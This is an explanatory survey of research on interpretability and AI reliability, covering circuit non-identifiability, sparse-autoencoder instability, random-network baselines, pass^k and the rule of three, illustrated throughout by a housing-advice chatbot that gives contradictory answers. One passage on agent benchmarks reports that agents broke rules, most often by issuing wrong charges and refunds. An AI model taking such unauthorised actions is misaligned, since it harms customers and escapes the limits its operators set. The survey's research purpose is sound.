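Knowing a mechanism may be more useful for telling which answers to distrust. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a Llama model with 8 billion weights would answer correctly when the prompts changed in ways that should not matter. They tested two such changes on each of five tasks. The changes included rewording the prompts, adding typos and switching to another language.

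One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A program would check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Researchers had already found where the model represents such intermediate results. Huang and colleagues take the result from the run they want to judge and copy it into runs on other questions that the model is known to answer correctly. If the copied result reliably leads to the answer that the model gave in the original run, the model probably worked the answer out in its usual way. The score is the share of successful copies:

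score = (1/k) Σ I{a_i = a}

Here a is the model's answer to the new question, a_i is its answer to known question i after the copying, and k is the number of known questions. I{a_i = a} is 1 if a_i matches a and 0 otherwise. In tasks with several intermediate results, the answer expected after the copying can also depend on the known question, so the method compares a_i with that expected answer instead of a.

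The table compares this score with a probe and with the model's confidence, the probability it gave to its answer. It lists each method's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, before and after a change to the currency format, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

| Method | Original prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
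| Copying intermediate results | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prompts but did little better than guessing on unfamiliar ones. It had presumably learned to rely on patterns that accompanied correct answers only when the prompts looked the same. On another task, rewording the prompts lowered a probe's AUC from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than guessing. Copying intermediate results was the best method for eight of the ten changes, with an average AUC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

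Unlike the classifier for short and long answers, this method does not need the correct answer to the new question, but someone must know how the model solves the task and run the model many more times. The method had less of an advantage where the mechanism was poorly understood. On an ordinary multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model's confidence was at least as good a guide. No one has worked out how a model decides whether faded paint justifies a deduction, so the method could not yet be used to judge the housing chatbot's answers.

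### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers who want to change a model's behaviour can also ask it to behave differently or train it further. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, compared these options with interpretability methods on two Gemma models. The models had to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. A separate test measured how well each method detected concepts in a text.

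| Method | Detecting a concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Adding the difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model write about it, which is a good reason not to assume that a direction in the activations causes a behaviour just because it predicts it. Counting words detected concepts with an AUC of 0.914, much better than the sparse autoencoders did. But Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired LoReFT's approach of training changes to a model's activations, so interpretability can contribute to a practical method without supplying the tool that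 people use.

Wu and colleagues suspected that poor labels explained part of the autoencoders' low score. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by choosing features that matched the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these labels, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still not as well as prompting. The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA's score comes from the old set of concepts. Prompting did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than in products.

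AxBench tests whether a method can steer a model, for example to write about a bridge, but not whether it can find out why two answers conflict. Orgad and colleagues argue that even partial insight into a model can rule out hypotheses and guide a repair. Still, the benchmark means that anyone who finds a suspicious feature should compare editing it with giving a plain instruction, such as "Apply the same rule whoever is asking", before concluding that the feature was worth finding.

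Most people cannot make that comparison, because nearly all the internal tools require the weights and activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that the most powerful models, whose safety is a major reason for doing interpretability research, are often closed to outsiders. Even with open models, the tools take specialist knowledge, and many studies analyse only a single next token, while a chatbot's reply can run to hundreds. The tenant can repeat, reword or reverse her question and paste in the law, but she would need help from someone who has the weights to search for the features that respond to "deduction".

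## When several explanations fit the same behaviour

Suppose the tenant gets that help. An engineer copies activations from the model's run on her question into its run on the landlord's, finds a dozen attention heads that together change his answer from yes to no, and reports that these heads caused the contradiction. A colleague repeats the work with slightly different settings and finds a dozen entirely different heads that do the same. A successful experiment is therefore not enough to single out the cause.

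Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that each network has just one ideal explanation, but that would be little help if thousands of others also passed the usual tests.

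### A network small enough to search completely

Nobody can check every possible explanation of a large network, so Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation of how the network does this has to include both an algorithm, here a combination of logic gates such as AND and OR, and the neurons that carry out each step.

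Some researchers start with the neurons. They look for a circuit that gives the right outputs on its own, then work out what its parts do. They judge a circuit by the share of inputs on which its output S(x) differs from the full network's output g(x):

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) Σ I{S(x) = g(x)}

Here n is the number of inputs tested, and I{S(x) = g(x)} is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. To interpret a circuit with no error, Méloux and colleagues chose a cut-off for each neuron and counted any activation above it as 1. They then noted which gate the neuron matched. One neuron can match several gates, depending on the cut-off. In one of their networks, a neuron was most active when neither input was 1, less active when only one was, and least active when both were. It computes "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321 and "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003.

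Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for neurons that carry it out. One way to compute XOR is to work out P, "at least one input is 1", and Q, "both inputs are 1", and then output 1 if P is true and Q is false. For the inputs (1, 0) the output is 1. If one replaces P with the value it has for the inputs (0, 0), the algorithm outputs 0. Copying the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold P should change the network's output in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the network agree:

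IIA = (1/m²) Σ_b Σ_s I{algorithm's output = network's output}

Here b is the input whose run the researcher alters, s is the input that supplies the replacement, and m is the number of possible inputs. XOR has four possible inputs, so each intermediate step has 16 swaps.

| Starting point | What Méloux and colleagues counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Circuits with no error | 85 |
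| Neurons | Average interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Neurons | Interpretations of all the circuits | 45,543 |
| Algorithm | Places where one of two candidate algorithms fits with an IIA of 1 | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. Most of the explanations contradict each other, because they name different gates or put the same gate in different neurons.

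The search rules probably inflate these numbers. Four possible inputs give few chances to catch a wrong explanation. The search also allowed only yes-or-no gates, but the neuron that passes for both "neither" and "not both" has three levels of activity and is more naturally described as tracking how many inputs are 1. Even so, all 159 placements passed a causal test that researchers also use on language models.

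Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with neurons, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

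### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation can also pass a test when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions shown, because it made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

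*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe could also predict the reviewer's verdict better than chance.

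Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations but not the probe's success, which probably comes from the input. Random layers still pass on traces of the words they receive, and a word like "dreadful" is strong evidence of a review's verdict. The probe shows that the verdict is recoverable from the activations, but not that the network computed it.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and compare the scores:

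p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, which is enough for a test at the 5% level. The researchers used 100. On every layer of the trained BERT, probes for positive reviews did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the input.

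The same mistake would be easy to make with the housing chatbot. An engineer could train a probe to predict from the chatbot's activations whether it will say yes about faded paint. If most questions that get a yes contain the word "deduction", the probe could score well just by detecting that word, and it would score well on a random network too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. The table applies them to the chatbot.

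| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another set of prompts or another random seed would have pointed to different heads | Repeat the analysis, correct for multiple comparisons and report the spread |
| Misspecification | The engineer looks for a few responsible heads, but even the best few account for little of the difference | Report how much remains unexplained, or allow other kinds of explanation |
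| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible explanations fit all the results equally well | Run experiments on which they disagree, or report both |
| Measuring something other than what is claimed | A probe can read the speaker's role from the activations, and the engineer concludes that the role decides the answer | Compare with random networks, and intervene |

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because more data of the same kind will not solve it. In methods that predict something from activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, it comes mainly from underspecification, where many different formulas fit the same data. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing only simpler formulas. In methods that intervene in the network, it comes mainly from overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same output.

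A minimal example of overdetermination has an input X, two parts A and B that each copy X, and an output that is 1 if A or B is 1. A circuit made of A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one made of B alone. Preferring the simplest explanation can't settle the matter, because A and B are interchangeable. What does settle it is forcing one part to 1 while X is 0:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
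|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted by "only A" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted by "only B" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted by "A and B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both parts remains. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which parts duplicate each other, or on which prompts, so they may not know what to force.

### Tools that disagree

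In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) compared popular methods for explaining a trained model's predictions and found that they often disagreed. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues call for principled measures for telling reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

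A single method can also give different results on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if they pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and 42% in a much smaller Pythia model. The overlap was lower for larger autoencoders, and lower for a newer design than for an older one.

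Some of the features that don't recur are meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored highly when tested. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. The seed can therefore affect a diagnosis of a model's behaviour. Sadanandan and Behzadan used one autoencoder when they traced a contradiction about fluid around the lungs to feature 3818, and another seed might not have produced that feature.

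Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing with a new seed, which averaged about 75%. Most features recurred in nearly every autoencoder or in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often.

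Taken together, the unstable features from one seed also covered much the same region of activation space as those from another. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field with their axes at different angles, and none of their coordinates would match. In such a case it is a mistake to treat a single feature as a part of the model, but the region as a whole may be real.

An investigator can therefore train several autoencoders and trust a feature more if it recurs across them. This check may help least with contradictions that depend on wording. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, the sort of details that can flip an answer.

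### Many circuits in one language model

The results on XOR would matter less if language models had only one circuit for each task. Researchers have tested this mostly on a task called indirect object identification. Given "After Priya and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", the model should continue with "Priya".

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that solve this task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits were right 100% of the time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, less than 4% of the network's total, and shared only 96. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times without the penalty, the circuits had 20 connections in common out of 6,560.

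Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full network had almost no effect, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task and should not count as *the* mechanism.

Their method shows that a circuit is sufficient without showing that the model normally uses it. A network with more than 30,000 connections contains an enormous number of possible circuits, and a search that rewards success may assemble one that works in isolation but plays no special part in normal operation. Chen and colleagues think the alternatives are always active rather than just backups. Either way, a perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is the one that produces the model's answer.

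Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how much the conclusion depends on the analyst. He listed seven choices that researchers make when they search for circuits, such as how to switch components off and how to measure success, and took every option from published software. He then ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 and the same task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and each result was summarised in a short statement of the circuit's size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers. Only 26.8% of pairs of statements agreed, by the same pairwise measure used earlier for a chatbot's repeated answers. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a small one in the late layers.

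Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Circuits of some sizes solved the task only about half the time, as guessing between two names would, so they are bad explanations and don't count as rivals to a good one. The safest conclusion is that, at least in this small model, an analyst's choices can change the answer to a question as basic as whether the layers involved are early or late.

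Circuits that look different might still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should write D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance.

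To check whether the tests were strong enough to detect a difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two rules that depended on different components. The same tests showed that the circuits in these networks worked differently.

Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way, because they tended to succeed and fail on different examples, with overlap barely above chance. The two studies are compatible, since Mahale varied the method of analysis and Makou and colleagues varied the input. Together they mean that a list of connections isn't enough to tell whether two circuits are rival explanations or two versions of the same one. To find out, one has to run each circuit on the other's prompts and check whether they make the same mistakes.

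The level of detail also affects what circuits show. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers are similar across examples of a task but also across different tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may handle examples of a single task by different mechanisms. If so, the tenant's and landlord's questions could use different circuits, and an engineer who looked for one circuit behind both answers would be starting from a false assumption.

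### Whether there has to be a single explanation

One reply is that having several explanations doesn't matter as long as the one used predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues accept this as a reasonable position, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts it. Under this view, researchers don't need to find the one true explanation, but they still have to choose between explanations. Two that fit every prompt tested so far can make different predictions about the next prompt, and a repair based on the wrong one may not keep working.

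*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reply by pointing out that biologists explain the same event at several levels. A biologist can say that a neuron fired, or that ion channels opened and closed and made it fire. Both explanations are true, and neither is the "real" one. Similarly, "the model confuses two senses of 'deduction'" and "these heads attend to the wrong word" could both be true of the chatbot.

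This resolves many apparent conflicts, but not those in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues kept the level and purpose fixed and still found explanations that assigned different gates to the same neurons. Physics has a similar case in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms. Physicists can safely use both because the two versions agree on every prediction, but nobody has shown this for two circuits in a language model.

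Better experiments may narrow the choice. Adding a test can only remove candidates, as forcing A and B to 1 did. But the 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed all the swaps in their test. Researchers can also search for neurons so flexibly that they get a high IIA for an algorithm the network doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend preferring simpler explanations, which helps in some cases, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that needing one more neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

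The results on toy networks may not apply to large models, either. Training on several gates reduced the number of explanations, so a chatbot might have fewer because it learns far more than six tasks. But larger networks had more explanations, and a chatbot is far larger. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. The studies of GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that those models still have the problem, but they are tiny by current standards, and the tasks are much simpler than judging a dispute about a deposit.

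### What an investigator may report

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) covers a situation close to the engineer's. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change needs. He used three small models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question of who the main character is, then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

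In most cases, the full set of 12 neurons made the model give the intermediate answer, Simba, while 12 random neurons never did. But all 12 were rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four were enough in a Qwen model, seven in a Gemma model and eight in a Llama model. Often, two groups with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had led by more. This pattern is plausible because almost any disturbance can tip a near-tie, but Yavuz chose the threshold of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the test needs repeating. If the pattern holds up, several explanations are most likely to fit where the model's confidence in its answer is lowest, and many contradictions probably occur there too.

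Yavuz also found that comparing with random neurons is not enough. In another test, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% in questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with those from a question about a different city changed almost nothing. The model depended on these neurons, but their values were nearly the same for every city, so they held no information specific to Paris. The engineer should likewise try copying activations from an unrelated question into her heads. If that also turns the landlord's yes into a no, the heads may have nothing to do with deposits.

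Suppose her heads and her colleague's both pass this check. They may not be rivals. If a lamp has two switches in series, turning off either one puts out the light, and nobody would ask which switch is the true explanation. The engineers can test for this by copying both sets of activations at once. The numbers here are invented:

| Heads that receive the tenant's activations | Logit of "yes" minus logit of "no" |
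|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| The engineer's | −0.4 |
| Her colleague's | −0.3 |
| Both | −0.5 |

The two changes lower the difference by 1.4 and 1.3 when made separately. If they worked independently, making both would lower it by 2.7, to −1.7. But making both lowers it hardly more than making either alone, which suggests that they affect the same chain of steps. To check, the engineer can copy activations into her own heads while holding her colleague's at their original values. If the answer returns to yes, her heads affect the answer through his, and the two findings belong in one explanation.

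If the explanations are rivals, the engineers need a prompt for which they lead to different predictions. Perhaps the heads she identified seem to respond to the word "deduction", while the heads he identified seem to respond to any word about taking money. She would then predict a no to "May I withhold something for faded paint?", and he would predict a yes. They should write down several predictions before running the prompts, so that neither can adjust an explanation to fit the results.

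What they may report depends on how far they get:

| Result | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| One group of heads flips the answer, and nobody has looked for others | Changing these heads is enough to change this answer |
| Two groups flip it, and one works through the other | Both are steps in one mechanism |
| Two groups flip it, and only one explanation predicts the answers to new wordings | The evidence favours that explanation for wordings of this kind |
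| Two groups flip it, and no experiment separates the explanations | Either change is enough, and the cause inside the network is unknown |

For the last case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits and the alternatives that the experiments ruled out. Mahale would add the share of reasonable analyses that reach the same conclusion. Yavuz would add how far ahead the original answer was and how small a group of neurons could flip it. Readers who learn that "yes" led by only 1.0 and that several unrelated groups could reverse it have good reason to put less weight on any one group.

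Whichever circuit is right, the engineers can still report that the change of wording flips the answer, because the behavioural tests established that.

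## Measuring reliability from outputs alone

Prompts and replies are also enough to measure how often a system fails. Suppose a tenants' charity wants to put the housing chatbot on its website. It can't see the weights, but it can write test questions, have a lawyer supply the right answers and count the replies that match. The result's usefulness to a tenant depends on what the charity counts and how closely its test resembles real use.

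### Accuracy and success on every try

Average accuracy is the share of all replies that are right. It doesn't distinguish a chatbot that gets a few questions wrong every time from one that gets any question wrong now and then. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers, introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all of k tries at a task succeed. If a system tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

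pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. Suppose the chatbot answers a question correctly in five of six tries, an accuracy of 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and only 5 exclude the wrong reply, so pass^4 is 33%. Programmers often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. It suits them because they can test several versions of a program and keep one that works. In this example pass@4 is 100%, but that doesn't help a tenant who can't tell which reply is wrong.

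Testers can also measure consistency by giving credit only if the system answers every version of a question correctly, for instance both the one with "keep my deposit" and the one with "make a deduction".

Two systems with the same accuracy can score very differently on these measures. In the table, one system has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while the other always fails the same tenth of the tasks.

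| | Errs at random | Always fails the same tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks right on all five tries | 59% | 90% |
| Tasks right by majority vote of five tries | 99% | 90% |

Most benchmarks report only the first row, yet the two systems need different remedies. Running the random one five times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate from 10% to under 1%. Voting doesn't help the other system, which fails the same tasks every time. Someone has to find those tasks, then correct the failures or pass the tasks to a person. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, consider consistent failures easier to manage because developers can debug them or put safeguards around them. But developers can do this only if someone identifies the failures first. Asking the same model again won't reveal them, but asking a different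 model might, since Tan and colleagues found that such errors largely differ from model to model.

Real systems fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try, but only 25% when it had to succeed on all eight tries. The second figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always failed the same tasks.

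### The rule of three

Suppose the charity puts 300 questions to the chatbot and every answer is right. The failure rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and statisticians look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, the charity can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the same rule helps drug companies estimate how high the risk of a side effect could be when nobody in a trial had it. Srivastava (2026) gives the exact numbers in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems: 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One failure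 in 300 trials would raise the charity's limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes independent trials, which can be hard to get. If the charity asks 30 questions ten times each, it has 300 replies. But if the chatbot gets most questions right every time or wrong every time, those replies give little more information than 30 trials would, and the limit is close to 10%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about developers' own reports. One of OpenAI's results comes from repeated attempts at a single task, so the attempts can't simply be counted as independent trials. A reported failure rate of 0% with no number of trials is even less informative, because it might be a small rate rounded down.

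The charity's questions must also be a fair sample of what tenants will ask, and its lawyer must notice every wrong answer. The charity can't keep adjusting the system prompt until the chatbot answers the same 300 questions correctly, because it would then have fitted the chatbot to the test.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test that combines repeated tries with variants of each question. It has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. More than half of the questions include an image.

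Eighteen models answered every question six times without tools. For the strictest score, Kelly and colleagues estimated pass^4 for each of the four questions in a family and multiplied the results to get the chance that all 16 answers would be right. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
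| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

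The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Randomness explains little of this drop for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" are only 0.4 points apart, so it nearly always gets a given question right every time or wrong every time. Its score drops to 92.4% when it has to be right all 16 times because the few questions it fails are spread over about ten families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a gap of 31 points, is much more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

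Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solve almost every family at least once. But one success in 16 tries over four different questions is weak evidence of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra apparently never solved about 2% of the individual questions, and success on other variants would show that it can do them only if the variants really are the same task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions produced only 11 failures in total. Reviewers had checked that the logic was the same in all four. The people who took the exam for comparison got 91% right without calculators, but they saw only the original questions, so nobody knows whether they would have found that variant harder too.

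A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. About 40% of the wrong answers were close, either off by one or wrong in a single element. In 8%, the tested model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that someone had changed. Small models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

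More reasoning helped with text but hardly with images. When Kelly and colleagues turned down Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning, its strictest score fell by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks and by 3 on vision. Scores on text-only task families are therefore the relevant ones for a chatbot that only reads text. On those tasks, the top nine models were right all 16 times in 83% to 97% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong at least once, so none of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. The exam is better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often one of them will mislead a tenant.

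### Agents that act

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot that only gives advice, because it can issue refunds or delete files. Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University that includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, measured the reliability of agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files. Every agent did every task five times. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and had the agents rate their own confidence. They grouped twelve metrics under four headings:

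| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take the same actions in the same order and cost about the same | Low for outcomes and costs. Agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and paraphrased instructions | High for failures and formats, but uneven for paraphrases |
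| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and whether it is higher for successes than for failures | The match has improved. Telling successes from failures has not improved on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm results | Newer models break fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

A task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that always fails scores 1 because it is perfectly consistent. The measure is closely related to pairwise agreement but gives an even split a score of zero. An early version mistakenly gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, and the team corrected it after four readers pointed out the error.

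Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the corrected scores. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. The most accurate agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures barely better than guessing would, with an AUC of 0.54.

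Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This trend is hard to interpret because their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Robustness was already near its maximum for many models, so it could hardly rise. But predictability tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at spotting its failures. An agent that succeeds half the time and always gives its confidence as 50% scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90% scores 0.91. The separate findings on consistency and confidence are therefore more convincing than the overall trend.

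Results may also differ for newer models. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Fable 5.1 was right all 16 times in 49.7% of families, and its successor in 73.7%. Accuracy on a single try also rose, from 85.7% to 93.4%, so this doesn't show that reliability improved separately from accuracy. But a user who only wants right answers every time may not care about the difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their blog post *New Paper* that reliability would stop being a separate concern if accuracy were high enough. They put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where the stakes are high.

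### What a test set leaves out

By the rule of three, demonstrating 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000. Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No one could establish that rate by test flights alone, because it would take 3 billion hours without such an error.

Rare failures matter because popular services answer many questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates total failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. If the charity's chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year and fails on 1% of them, it gives tenants bad advice 2,000 times. A test that finds no failures in 300 answers can't rule out a failure rate this high.

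A failure rate also applies only to the mix of questions it was measured on. Suppose the chatbot gets 99% of questions about deposits right but only 80% of those about heating. A test with nine deposit questions for every heating question gives an accuracy of 97%. In a cold winter, when half the questions are about heating, accuracy drops to about 90% although the chatbot hasn't changed. The charity can correct for this if it has tested both kinds of question separately, but not for a kind of question it never thought of. Engineers classically define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't carry over directly to agents, partly because nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will meet.

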